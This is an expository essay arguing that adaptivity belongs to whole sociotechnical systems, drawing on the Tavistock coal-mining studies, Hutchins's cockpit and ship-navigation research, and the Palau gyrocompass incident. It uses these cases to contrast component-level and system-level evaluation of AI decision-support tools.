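# Adaptivity as a property of whole sociotechnical systems: the distributed cognition argument and the evaluation of AI decision support

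## What does it mean to say that adaptivity belongs to a whole system?

A sociotechnical system consists of the people, tools, procedures and organisation that carry out some work together. Examples include a hospital ward, a ship's bridge and a café kitchen. Adaptivity is such a system's ability to change how it works so that it still meets its purpose when conditions change. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in several fields have argued that this ability belongs to the system as a whole. On their view, it arises from the way people and equipment work together, so testing each person or machine separately cannot show how well the whole system will adapt.

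A component is one person, tool, AI model or procedure considered apart from the system it works in. The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour a researcher wants to explain, such as one pilot or the whole cockpit. An emergent property is a property of a whole that depends on how its parts are organised and interact, as well as on which parts it has. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense because the same cars and drivers would keep moving if they were spaced differently. Some philosophers reserve the word for properties that would stay unexplained even if we knew everything about the parts and their arrangement. Showing that a property is emergent in this much stronger sense requires separate arguments.

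Calling a person a component is a convenient way to describe their role, but Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise their own field for reducing people to parts of work systems. They trace this habit to a mechanical analogy at least as old as Newton.

People often confuse adaptivity with accuracy, reliability or robustness. Take a small café where the waiter types each order into a tablet and a printer in the kitchen produces a slip for the cook. Accuracy is the share of customers who get what they ordered. The café is reliable if that share stays the same from one ordinary day to the next, and robust if the same routine still works with a Saturday crowd, perhaps because the cook and the printer have spare capacity. Suppose the printer breaks, and within a few minutes the waiter is calling orders through the hatch, the cook is repeating them back, and they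 are lining up empty plates to keep track of whose turn it is. Adaptivity is this ability to change the method and still serve the same purpose. The owner could have learned very little about it from months of perfect slips. Their success also wouldn't show much about how they would handle other problems, and they might be helpless if the gas went off. A system is adaptive only with respect to a particular purpose and range of changes.

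### Coal faces, control rooms and ships' bridges

The word "sociotechnical" comes from fieldwork on British coal mining that began in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. Trist (1981) recounts this work in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In the newly nationalised mines, productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had managed themselves and taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. "Longwall" mining, in which a large workforce strips one long face in a fixed sequence of tasks over three shifts, broke up those groups. Each man now had one task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the damage in a 1951 article. They had also seen men on a new seam at Bamforth's old colliery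 return to self-governing groups at a higher level of mechanisation, with high output and low absenteeism. Trist concluded that the basic unit was the work system rather than the single jobs into which an engineer could divide it.

A later Tavistock study, reported by Trist, Higgin and colleagues in *Alternative Work Organizations*, came close to an experiment. It compared two longwall teams in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same task roles. The "conventional" team had 38 men in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. The "composite" team had 41 men who shared their pay equally, rotated through the tasks and carried on with whatever job came next. On the conventional face, about a quarter of all working time was spent on jobs that one group had created for another. Fillers, for example, left coal behind, and the men who moved the conveyor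 had to clear it before they could start. Work on the conventional face was behind schedule at the end of 69 per cent of filling shifts, compared with 5 per cent on the composite face. The conventional team missed a scheduled cut after 12 weeks, while the composite team ran for 65 weeks without missing one. After allowing for differences in the seam and the haulage, the researchers estimated output at 78 per cent of the face's potential for the conventional team and 95 per cent for the composite team.

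The two teams also differed in what they could do about a delay. A conventional group that finished early could not start on the next task, because it belonged to another group. Only management could correct a lag, by paying one group to do another's work or sending in extra men, whereas the composite team caught up by itself. The colliery's managers had thought the conventional face perfectly normal, and when they first saw the results they did not believe the team's organisation could be the cause.

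The gaps are large, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation. The composite men practised several tasks while the conventional men did one each, the pay schemes differed, and the comparison covered only one face of each kind. Trist and colleagues expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones.

Their second comparison is better evidence, and it bears directly on adaptivity. It involved two composite teams working adjacent stretches of the same seam, with the same technology, pay agreement and seam conditions. The researchers found no difference in the teams' qualifications or experience. Over time, though, the men on No. 1 Panel had come to keep mostly to their own jobs and workplaces, while those on No. 2 Panel moved freely between jobs, shifts and faces. For some fifteen months this made a difference of only two or three per cent in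 how much of the available coal they got out. Then the coal thinned and contained more stone, the usable shift shortened, and management ordered deeper cuts to keep production up, until each filler was handling 17.5 tons a shift. The incidence of single days off doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2.

Trist and colleagues attributed the difference to rules that each team had made for itself. A shift on No. 1 Panel that inherited unfinished work insisted on clearing all of it before handing over, so in bad conditions the strain fell on particular men. No. 2 Panel let a backlog run on for two or three shifts. In bad conditions its members also moved less freely between jobs and kept the most experienced men in the most important roles. The two panels did not differ in their men's qualifications. Two teams are a tiny sample, and the men had picked their own workmates, so the researchers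 may have missed some difference of character. Still, the comparison is a good demonstration that systems with similar parts can adapt in different ways.

Researchers who studied control rooms reached a similar position thirty years later. Cognitive systems engineering developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had been so confused about what was happening inside the plant. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) proposed studying people and machines as one unit doing cognitive work, a "joint cognitive system", instead of breaking the system into parts on mechanistic principles. They also defined a cognitive system as an adaptive one, which uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. That may be a sensible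 way to direct research, but it makes adaptivity part of the definition of the whole system, so the definition can't be used as evidence that adaptivity belongs to the whole.

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist working for the US Navy, was studying what a ship's engineering crew knew when he visited the navigation bridge in November 1980 and became interested in the team there. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, recalls that he still had individuals in mind when he began a full study in 1984, and that he saw how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a group only after his first period at sea. He moved his unit of analysis "out beyond the skin of the individual person" and treated the team as a computing system. This led to distributed cognition, the approach that studies remembering, computing and deciding as processes spread over people and artefacts. Hutchins later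 applied it to the way an airline cockpit remembers its speeds. The book also describes how a team had to reorganise its work on the spot after the loss of a ship's gyrocompass.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed cognition*, turned the approach into a programme for designing computer systems, and their paper is the usual short statement of it. They distinguish three kinds of distribution, and the café has all three. A process may be spread across people, as when the waiter knows who ordered the soup and the cook knows how long it will take. It may run between people and artefacts, as when the cook reads a slip instead of memorising the order. It may also stretch over time, so that earlier work changes the nature of later work, as when a menu someone wrote in the morning limits the mistakes anyone can make in the evening.

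Hollan and colleagues also report an argument that social organisation is a form of cognitive architecture. Cognitive processes move and transform information. If information takes stable paths through a group, those paths reflect an underlying architecture, much as the connections inside a computer do. Social organisation, together with the setting of the work, largely determines those paths. If the argument is right, a group can change what it is able to do by rerouting information, even if its members and tools stay the same. They expect to find systems that configure themselves in this way, coordinating different parts for different functions. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and they concede that the individual is the right unit of analysis for some phenomena.

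### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The claim that adaptivity belongs to the whole system can mean different things, which some notation helps to distinguish. Let *A* be how well a system adapts to some change. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be what separate tests show about its *n* components, and let *R* be the relations among those components, such as who talks to whom, who may overrule whom, and which tasks must wait for others.

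The weak form of the thesis is that *A* depends on the interactions, *R*, as well as on the *c*'s. Hardly anyone would deny this. Two equally skilled crews will cope differently with a surprise if the members of only one crew share information with each other.

The middle form is the claim that isolated tests of the parts do not predict how the system adapts. Someone who knows all the *c*'s but nothing about *R* will forecast *A* badly. This is much stronger than the weak form, because relations might matter a great deal and yet be much the same everywhere. If every café in a chain used the same routine, the owners could hire on individual tests and predict the results well enough. The middle form is therefore an empirical claim that comes in degrees and may hold for one kind of work but not another. Hutchins commits himself to a version of it when he writes that groups must have cognitive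 properties "not predictable from a knowledge of the properties of the individuals in the group". He makes this depend on how the group is organised, so he rules out only prediction from the individuals alone. His "must" rests on an analogy with the division of labour, where social organisation gives a group properties very different from those of its members. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not establish how large the effect is in any given case.

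The strong form is that no knowledge of the parts and their relations, however complete, could explain *A*. This is a much bolder claim, and the coal study does not support it. Trist and colleagues explained why No. 2 Panel coped better by describing who moved where, who took over whose backlog and which men held the critical jobs, all of which are facts about the parts and their relations. In general, the better a field study explains an episode of adaptation in these terms, the less reason it gives to believe the strong form. Because the slogan that a whole is more than the sum of its parts fits all three claims equally well, there is good reason to distrust it.

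For AI tools that advise human decision-makers, the middle form is the one with practical consequences. Component evaluation tests the tool alone, for example by measuring a model's accuracy on a fixed set of cases, while system evaluation tests people, tools and organisation together on the outcome that matters. If the middle form holds for this kind of work, a hospital could install the more accurate of two models and get worse decisions, or discover only when conditions change that its staff can no longer work around the model's mistakes. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods made much the same case against a style of building expert systems, the AI advisers of the day, in which designers judged a program by whether its answers were usually correct. Such a program leaves a person to feed it data and catch its bad answers. Woods noted that very little was known about how well people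 catch them, and that people may lose the skill if they seldom practise it. He also drew on early models of an automated detector backed by a human decision-maker, in which even a sensitive detector quickly becomes less useful to the person once it is biased for or against reporting an event. He concluded that the person and machine together may do no better than the machine alone and could do worse. But the adviser he analysed was hypothetical, so his argument shows that the danger is real but not how often it occurs or how large it is.

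## How can a crew and its instruments do what no member does alone?

The standard worked example of distributed cognition is a routine task in which airline pilots keep track of how slowly they can safely fly as they come in to land. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast cruising and can't produce enough lift at low speed, so before landing the crew extend slats from its front edge and flaps from its rear edge. These enlarge the wing and let the aircraft slow down without stalling (abruptly losing lift). Each setting has a minimum speed that leaves a reasonable margin above the stall. The minimum speeds rise with the aircraft's weight, so the crew need a new set for each landing. They can't extend everything early, because the air at high speed would strain the flaps and slats. They have to change the wing's shape several times, each time near a particular speed, while their workload is increasing.

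In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins explains how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, manage this. He was a qualified commercial pilot and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, but his somewhat stylised account follows an airline's operations manual because he thought examples from real flights would swamp non-pilots in technical detail.

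He asks how the system represents information and how it transforms those representations and passes them on, which are the questions psychologists ask about a single mind. A representational state is the information that a medium holds at a given moment. The medium may be a spoken number, a marker on a dial or somebody's memory. A psychologist has to infer what goes on inside a head, but an observer in a cockpit can see or hear many of the representational states and follow them from one medium to the next.

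### One landing, step by step

At any moment one pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the aircraft. The "pilot not flying" talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists and operates the other systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's gross weight from a display on the centre panel, which shows 121,600 lb in Hutchins's drawing. The pilot then turns to the 122,000 lb page in a booklet of speed cards, which usually has a page for every 2,000 lb. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with only the slats extended, and 152 knots with the flaps at 15 degrees as well. The landing speed, with the flaps at 40 degrees, is 128 knots. The pilot doesn't have to do any arithmetic, because the speeds for each weight are already printed on its page.

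The pilot not flying puts the open booklet where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four black markers, called speed bugs, that slide around its rim. Both pilots set their markers to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

The pilots use the markers ten to fifteen minutes later, when the aircraft begins to slow for the approach. As the needle on the dial falls towards 227, the pilot flying calls out the name of the next wing setting. The pilot not flying should check that the speed suits the request before moving a handle to the label with the matching name. At some airlines, both pilots must also confirm from an indicator that the slats have moved before they let the speed drop further. The crew makes the later changes in the same way.

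For one item on the final approach checklist, each pilot compares the markers on his or her own dial with those on the other dial and with the card, and says aloud that they are set and cross-checked. At about 1,000 feet above the airfield, the crew select the last flap setting. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out something like "plus four, seven down", which means four knots faster than the target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. With the final flaps out, that pilot also speaks up whenever the speed differs from the target by more than five knots.

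By now the same few numbers have existed in print, in speech, as positions on two dials and presumably in memory, and these media have different strengths. The card stays the same for the working life of the aircraft, whatever the crew do, and once open it also records which weight they chose. Speech is gone in a moment, but it reaches a pilot whose eyes are busy, and the read-back gives the speaker a chance to catch a misheard number. The markers last for only one approach, but they survive interruptions that would make a person forget a number, so the crew can work out the speeds during a quiet period and use them in a busy one.

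Some of the checking seems to be unintended. The pilot flying asks for a flap setting and the other pilot selects it, probably so that the pilot flying can keep their hands on the controls while the flaps move and the nose tends to pitch. As a side effect, two people consider every flap change.

The checks are less independent than they look, though. If one pilot sets a marker to 117 instead of 177, that dial will disagree with the other dial and with the card, so the cross-check will probably expose the slip. But if the pilot not flying opened the booklet at the wrong page, both dials will match the card. To catch this error, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display, which is only a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds seem odd for the aircraft. Hutchins points out that the comparison is easy, but he thinks how much of this extra checking a crew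 does may depend on the time they have and their sense of whether things are going well.

### Why the markers don't improve anyone's memory

The speed bugs change the pilot's job without improving the pilot's ability to recall. Without these markers, a pilot would have to remember each speed, read the needle against the scale and compare the two numbers. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker. The pilot still needs to know which wing setting goes with which marker, but may have forgotten the number 177 altogether. Hutchins therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, and describes them as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

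He says a system has a memory if it creates a representational state, saves it and later uses it to organize what happens. The cockpit has a memory by this definition, which leaves open whether it also has a mind. Because the pilots' recall is only part of that memory, a researcher who tested their recall of the speeds would learn little about how well the crew will control them.

Pilots also use a fifth marker, the "salmon bug", in a way that nobody designed it for. The bug, named for its orange colour, sits inside the instrument and marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide on the part of the scale that pilots use for landing. The pilot not flying must report any deviation of more than five knots. That pilot could subtract one speed from the other, but it is quicker to check whether the needle points at any part of the bug. If it does, the speed is within five knots of the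 target.

An engineer who had worked on the equivalent instrument for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification did not give a width for the base. The engineers made it wide enough to find easily but narrow enough never to hide more than one large tick on the scale. They chose the width for legibility and did not realize that it also gave pilots a way to measure distances on the scale.

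A later designer can remove such a benefit just as unknowingly. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA, Hutchins discusses the "speed tapes" that replaced dials in many newer cockpits. A tape is a vertical strip of numbers on a screen. It shows the current speed accurately and legibly, yet many pilots complained that it made them uncomfortable and had trouble explaining why. Hutchins's explanation is that a dial looks different at different speeds and always shows the whole range, so pilots can tell from the corner of an eye whether they are fast or slow. A tape looks much the same at any speed, so they have to look straight at it and read the number. He also mentions that a loss of speed awareness with a tape has been linked to at least one fatal accident.

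A bench test of the two instruments' accuracy would have missed this difference. The tape illustrates how component evaluation can go wrong, but Hutchins explained the pilots' unease without measuring how many more errors they made. His account of the landing has the same limit. Although he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, he did not compare crews with and without markers. His study therefore shows how the arrangement works, but not how much safety each part adds.

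The landing is also a routine, and a routine that works is evidence of reliability rather than adaptivity. But the crew may be able to adapt when one source of information fails, because the same information is available from others. If radio chatter drowned out the spoken speeds, the pilot flying could read them from the card or from the other pilot's dial. If the booklet went missing, the crew could turn to tables in the operating manual.

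### How a cockpit forgets

A path helps only if somebody takes it in time. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, find the earlier work lacking on this point. They regard Hutchins's paper, and a 2011 study by Henriqson and colleagues of how cockpits calculate speeds, as an advance on research about individual pilots. But they think both fall short of describing pilots and cockpit together as a joint cognitive system.

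Their evidence came from pilots in flight simulators. They recorded pilots thinking aloud, followed them through their regular assessments and debriefings, and played recordings back to prompt their recollections. They argue that much of flying consists of bodily know-how that unfolds in a set order and rhythm, in patterns they call "kinetic melodies". These patterns are easiest to notice when pilots fly more than one type of aircraft, because a pattern from one cockpit can start up in another that has a different layout and requires different thinking. Roth and colleagues use this to explain how crews forget speeds or fail to calculate them.

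The criticism that Hutchins's account is too static seems a little harsh, since he says a good deal about when the crew do things and describes the pilots' memory as a continual interaction with their surroundings. But his analysis mostly traces where a number can go, and it treats the speed card as available to both pilots as soon as it is on display. If Roth and colleagues are right, the card helps only if looking at it fits into the flow of the pilot's actions. An analyst would then have to study the order and timing of a crew's movements as well as the positions of the instruments.

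Roth and colleagues also make a theoretical claim about components. Most accounts treat pilots and instruments as separate things that exchange information. On theirs, neither can be specified without the other, and they compare this to a set of differential equations in which the variables cannot be separated. In a simple version, let *x* be the state of the pilot and *y* the state of the aircraft, with

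d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*).

The pilot and the aircraft each respond to what the other is doing, so nobody can work out the pilot's behaviour first and add the aircraft afterwards. If flying is like this, tests of a pilot away from the cockpit will often mislead, as the middle form of the adaptivity thesis holds. The comparison doesn't support the strong form, because someone who knew both *f* and *g* could still calculate how pilot and aircraft would behave together.

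Their best evidence also suggests that the individual matters to some extent. A habit that shows up in the wrong cockpit must have come with the pilot, and an examiner could look for it in advance. Hutchins's later work moved in a similar direction. In his description of that project, *Robust Embodied Navigation*, he reports going back to his videos of ship navigation with the hypothesis that the team could cope with disturbances partly because of how its members used their bodies.

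### Three lines on a chart

A ship's navigation team spreads a calculation over more people. When a large navy ship was near land, the team Hutchins studied had to find its position, usually every three minutes. Charles Bazerman outlines the routine in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) on *Cognition in the Wild*. The team has up to ten members. Two of them stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with a telescopic sight called an alidade, and between them they sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. The sight also shows a scale driven by the ship's gyrocompass, whose later failure forced the team to reorganise. From this scale they read the bearing of each landmark, which is its direction in degrees, and report it by telephone to a recorder on the bridge. The recorder logs the bearings and repeats them aloud. A plotter then uses a tool like a protractor to draw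 each bearing as a line on the chart, and the lines cross at the ship's position.

No one on a ship's navigation team is aware of everything that is going on, or needs to be. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg quotes Hutchins's description of each step as "a trivial task for the person who performs it". One person lines up a sight, another writes down three digits, and because the steps come in the right order, the team computes the ship's position. Blomberg finds it contentious to credit such a system with agency, but accepts that describing its activity as a computation seems appropriate.

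In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams during real operations on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. All the teams still did their job satisfactorily because their members caught and corrected nearly every error. Someone who saw only the finished positions would have had little reason to suspect any mistakes.

Part of the explanation is geometrical. Two bearing lines are enough to fix a position, but any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so the position looks equally convincing whether the bearings are right or wrong. A third line almost never passes exactly through the same point. It forms a small triangle with the other two, and a mistake in any bearing makes the triangle bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong without looking for errors.

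The crew can't tell from the size of the triangle who made the mistake or why, but the way sailors are promoted helps. Novices start by taking bearings, the simplest job, and later process the bearings that others take, so they move through the jobs in the same order as the information does. The person who notices an error has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can often guess what happened. Seifert and Hutchins say that the Navy apparently did not plan this match, and that such a system could work without it.

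They also noticed that under this arrangement an absurd bearing can pass through several people before anyone objects, because only the plotter has to treat it as a direction. To the person at the sight, it may be just three digits to read out. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving the bearing takers a display of the full 360-degree circle to remind them which way their number points. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and takes no part in the calculation. If the evaluator helped with the work, the team could make fewer errors but might miss more of those that remained.

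### When more communication makes a group worse

This could suggest that crews should tell each other more, and a case from aviation seems to support the idea. In the late 1980s, a major airline introduced a rule to stop its pilots from straying from the altitudes controllers had assigned. The pilot who entered a new altitude into the autopilot had to announce it and point at the display until the other pilot read the number aloud. Hutchins traced how information moved under both procedures and counted four opportunities to detect an error in the old one and eight in the new. The pilots and instruments were the same, and only the way they interacted had changed. His count does not show how many deviations the rule prevented, because pilots can miss an opportunity to catch an error.

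In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used a computer simulation to study how communication affects a group's judgement, and found that more communication is not always better. Each member of his simulated groups was a connectionist network, a set of simple units joined by links of different strengths. Each unit represented a hypothesis about the situation. An active unit strengthened the hypotheses that fit with it and weakened those that conflicted with it, until the network settled into a coherent pattern, which was its interpretation of the situation.

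Hutchins explains that the interpretation a network reaches on its own depends on how its hypotheses constrain one another, what evidence it receives from outside, and which hypotheses are active at the start. Each network has a confirmation bias, meaning that it tends to keep its current interpretation despite contrary evidence. But networks that differ in any of these three respects are likely to reach different interpretations, so the group still explores several possibilities.

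Hutchins then let the networks influence one another. He ran the same community repeatedly, each time increasing its "persuasiveness", which is how strongly one network's state affects another's. As persuasiveness rose, the networks reached an interpretation faster. At high settings, groups of networks rushed to one interpretation or the other and then hardly responded to new evidence. He concluded that a community with extremely rich communication would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual in it.

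The likely reason is that a network has no means of telling a neighbour's opinion from a fact about the world. Some of the agreement it receives is its own earlier opinion coming back to it. A simple calculation, which is not part of Hutchins's model, shows how much a group can lose in this way. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity and average their answers, that each person's error has the same variance, and that any two errors have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average, as a fraction of one person's variance, is then

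*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

If ten people make independent, equally variable errors, the variance of their average error is 0.1 times the variance of one person's error. If talking to each other raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, this ratio rises to 0.55, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.5.

Hutchins asks whether human communication could ever be rich enough to produce the extreme version, and answers "Perhaps". He cites a 1982 study in which Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to a crime to describe the suspect together. The group descriptions were more complete than the individual ones, but they also contained significantly more false details, many of them stereotypes. The finding is suggestive, but witnesses pooling their memories are doing something rather different from a crew trying to interpret a changing situation.

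Later simulations support the general point but qualify it. *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* reports that densely connected teams find worse solutions than sparsely connected ones but can agree on them with less time and effort. A crew with thirty seconds to decide may reasonably prefer the faster agreement. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), also using network models, finds that moderate confirmation bias often helps a group to learn, while strong bias can hurt it. A test of one member alone would count the bias as a defect in both cases. These results come from simplified models, so they can't be used to determine how much an airline's or a navy's crews should talk.

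They do help explain why the altitude rule was clever. The second pilot has to read the number from the display rather than repeat what the first pilot said, so the rule adds a fresh look at the instrument as well as communication. A pilot who sets the speed bugs by copying the other pilot's dial gets the numbers just as quickly, but the two dials will then agree even if the first one was wrong.

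## How did a navigation team adapt without anyone planning the change?

Hutchins's main evidence that a team can adapt as a whole comes from an engineering breakdown on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*. The breakdown disabled the ship's main gyrocompass as it was entering a narrow channel on its way into harbour. The navigation team still had to keep fixing the ship's position but could no longer do so in the usual way. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the team searched rather chaotically before settling on a stable new way of working. In retrospect it looked like the work of a good designer, but nobody had designed it, and Hutchins argues that the members had not worked it out in advance either. He concludes that the organisation itself discovered the solution before any of its members did.

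This is a surprising claim about a few people adding up numbers. Whether it is literally true depends on what they did.

### Four numbers in place of one

While the gyrocompass was working, the person at the sight could read a landmark's true bearing (its direction, measured clockwise from true north) directly from the scale. After the gyrocompass failed, the sight gave only the relative bearing, the angle measured clockwise from the ship's bow. To convert relative bearings into true ones, the team had to know which way the bow was pointing.

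The ship still had a magnetic compass, but a magnetic compass needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, and it depends on where the ship is. Deviation is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes in the compass. It changes as the ship turns, so navigators look it up for the heading they are on. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, a later paper that returns to the incident, gives the full sum as

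*TB* = *C* + *D* + *V* + *RB*,

where *TB* is the true bearing, *C* the compass heading, *D* the deviation, *V* the variation and *RB* the relative bearing.

In an invented example, the compass reads 210°, the deviation is 2° west and the variation is 14° east. Navigators add easterly corrections and subtract westerly ones, so the ship's true heading is 210 − 2 + 14 = 222°. If a lighthouse has a relative bearing of 300°, its true bearing is 222 + 300 = 522°, which is the same direction as 162° because a full circle is 360°.

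A fix normally uses three landmarks. If the team works out each bearing from the beginning, it does three additions per landmark, or nine in total (counting a subtraction as an addition). But the true heading is the same for all three landmarks, so the team can work it out once, with two additions, and then add each relative bearing to it, for a total of five. For *n* landmarks, the first method takes 3*n* additions and the second takes *n* + 2.

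The shorter method works only if the ship holds its heading while the team takes the sightings. If the bow swings 3° after someone reads the compass, any later bearing will be wrong by 3°.

### A division of labour that grew out of waiting

The team could add the terms in any order and get the same total, but the order affected how much arithmetic there was, who had to wait for whom, and how many intermediate results someone had to remember. According to a reading guide from Hutchins's university, UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, the team tried 13 orderings, and how it organised the calculation depended on which data were available when.

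This makes sense because the four numbers come from different places. The relative bearing comes from the sights, the heading from the compass, and the variation from the chart. Nobody can look up the deviation until they have the heading. People who start with whichever number they get first will add the numbers in different orders for different landmarks.

An example with two imaginary workers shows how a division of labour could arise from this. Ana does the sums, and Ben reads the compass for her. The three relative bearings reach Ana almost together, and she falls behind because she asks Ben for the heading before each sum. Ben has nothing to do between her requests, so he starts making the corrections himself and gives her the true heading instead of the raw reading. At the second landmark, Ana realises that he is about to repeat the number he gave her for the first, so she stops asking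 in order to catch up. Ben now works out the heading once for each fix, and Ana adds the three relative bearings to it. They do five additions instead of nine, although neither of them set out to reduce the number.

Their arrangement is also likely to last, because neither can make their own job easier by changing it alone. Ana would fall behind again if she took back the whole sum, and she would soon complain if Ben went back to giving her raw readings.

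Hutchins attributes the *Palau* team's new division of labour to adjustments of this kind. Individuals responded to what seemed to be local demands of the task, and nobody guided the changes using a picture of the team's overall activity. The members may have understood the arrangement, and so learned it, after it was in place. But he says that some aspects of the response do appear to have come from conscious reflection. For instance, the members knew that their positions were poor and deliberately looked for the cause.

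The evidence that the division of labour arose without reflection is less direct. Hutchins worked from recordings, which preserve only what people said and did. A recording might look the same whether a member silently noticed that the heading could serve for all three bearings or drifted into reusing it. The safer conclusion is that nobody planned the arrangement for the team as a whole.

Button (1997), in a *Book Review* of *Cognition in the Wild*, praised Hutchins's description of navigation but argued that it would be just as convincing without any of the cognitive theory. That seems right about this incident. One could say that each member made their own job easier, and that this produced an efficient arrangement none of them had in mind, without saying that the organisation discovered it. This plainer version is still an important claim about adaptivity, because asking every member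 the day before what they would do if the gyrocompass failed could not have revealed the arrangement. Nobody had yet thought of it. An observer who also knew when each number would arrive, and how busy each person would be, might have had a better chance of predicting it.

### The number that was missing

The team's first problem was that its formula left out deviation. Hutchins reports that the crew tried different versions of this formula for 38 lines of position. At three lines per fix, that is more than twelve fixes, which would have taken over half an hour at the team's usual pace of one fix every three minutes.

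Local adjustments could not solve this problem. They can make a calculation quicker or spread it more evenly across the team, but rearranging three numbers does not supply a missing fourth. A team could therefore become very good at dividing the work and still calculate the wrong sum.

The error was also hard to trace. A misread bearing puts one line on the chart in the wrong place, but if everyone leaves out the deviation, all three lines are wrong by the same angle, and the triangle they form is usually too big even though the team has read every bearing correctly. A small angle matters in a narrow channel. To use invented figures again, with a deviation of 2° and a landmark two nautical miles away, the line would pass about 130 metres to one side of the ship.

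Hutchins says his 1995 account failed to explain how the team discovered the missing term. The discovery looked like a sudden insight, and nothing in the sums leading up to it suggested that the team was getting closer. He went back to his videos and looked at how the plotter moved his hands.

The plotter had drawn three lines, and the triangle they formed was unacceptably large. The team had checked the lines and tested at least one possible source of error for each. The plotter then took his hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, set the arm roughly along the line to one landmark and nudged it clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller. He did the same at the second landmark. Then he said the third bearing aloud, 120 degrees, picked up the hoey and began to move its arm towards that mark on the scale.

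Turning the hoey's arm clockwise moves it to larger numbers on the scale. Hutchins thinks that the plotter, while moving the arm, also imagined turning the third line a little clockwise, and then remembered that he had moved the other two the same way a few seconds before. All three bearings therefore needed to be slightly larger. Deviation is a small correction that applies equally to every bearing, so this pattern could well have reminded someone who knew about it. Once the team included the deviation term, it gradually became able to plot accurate positions again.

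The explanation is ingenious and accounts for the timing of the discovery, but the recording shows only part of it. The two nudges are visible, but the imagined third one is an inference, and Hutchins says that the last step, from "all three should be larger" to "we have left something out", is hidden from view. He is also interpreting a single event whose outcome he knew.

Hutchins describes how navigators work with lines they have not drawn. They picture them on the chart, sweep a finger through the air half a metre above it, trace them on its surface, or lay the hoey where a line might go. None of this is formally part of plotting a position, so a study of the ergonomics of plotting would probably cover only the last step, in which the navigator lines up the tool exactly and draws the line. He suggests that variation in these apparently irrelevant movements may help people adapt when the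 routine breaks down, in which case such a study would miss one way the tools mattered.

The discovery also complicates his claim about the organisation. One man found the missing term, with help from a chart and a plotting tool, and he could do so only because he already knew what deviation was. Testing the man's knowledge the day before would have helped an examiner predict how the team would cope, but not when he would think of deviation.

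Including deviation also gave the team more reason to share the heading. Sharing reduces the additions needed for a fix from six to four in the incomplete formula, and from nine to five in the correct one. Whoever looks up the deviation must already have the compass heading, so it is convenient for the same person to combine them. This may have helped the new arrangement to settle, though the arithmetic alone does not prove that it did.

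### Why it helps to know each other's jobs

Ben could take over part of Ana's sum only because he knew how to do it. Overlapping knowledge lets work move to whoever has time for it and lets people catch each other's mistakes. Navigation teams have a lot of this overlap, partly because of the way sailors are promoted. Seifert and Hutchins also explain why such a team will always make errors, even if nobody is tired or careless. Experienced people leave, and the novices who replace them can learn much of the work only by doing it with others, so the team has to train them while it navigates the ship.

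They list what a person needs to notice an error: access to the mistake or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and attention to spare. A different perspective on the task, such as the plotter's, also helps. Each member's "horizon of observation" is what they can see and hear of the others' work. A wider horizon lets people catch more errors but also exposes them to more distraction.

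One of their examples shows how correcting an error can also teach. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that if the ship kept going west to that point, it could not be back by 1600.

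Suppose the ship was one hour's sailing from the harbour. To reach the novice's mark, four hours out, it would have to sail west until 1500, and it would not get home until 1900. The right method is to subtract the hour it already needs for the return from the four hours available, and spend half of the remaining three going west. The ship would then turn round at 1330 and get home at 1600. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the novice knew part of the method, since he had measured the distance properly. A more experienced colleague could therefore see from his mistake which part he was missing. Anyone within earshot could also learn from the correction, and the person who gave it got some practice in spotting errors.

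The teaching was often worse than this. Sometimes the only feedback was a complaint or an instruction to do better, because the person who had noticed the mistake had their own job to finish. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that heavy workloads may both cause more errors and leave people less attention for catching them. Losing a gyrocompass can have both effects, because it gives the whole team extra arithmetic, including the people who could catch the others' mistakes.

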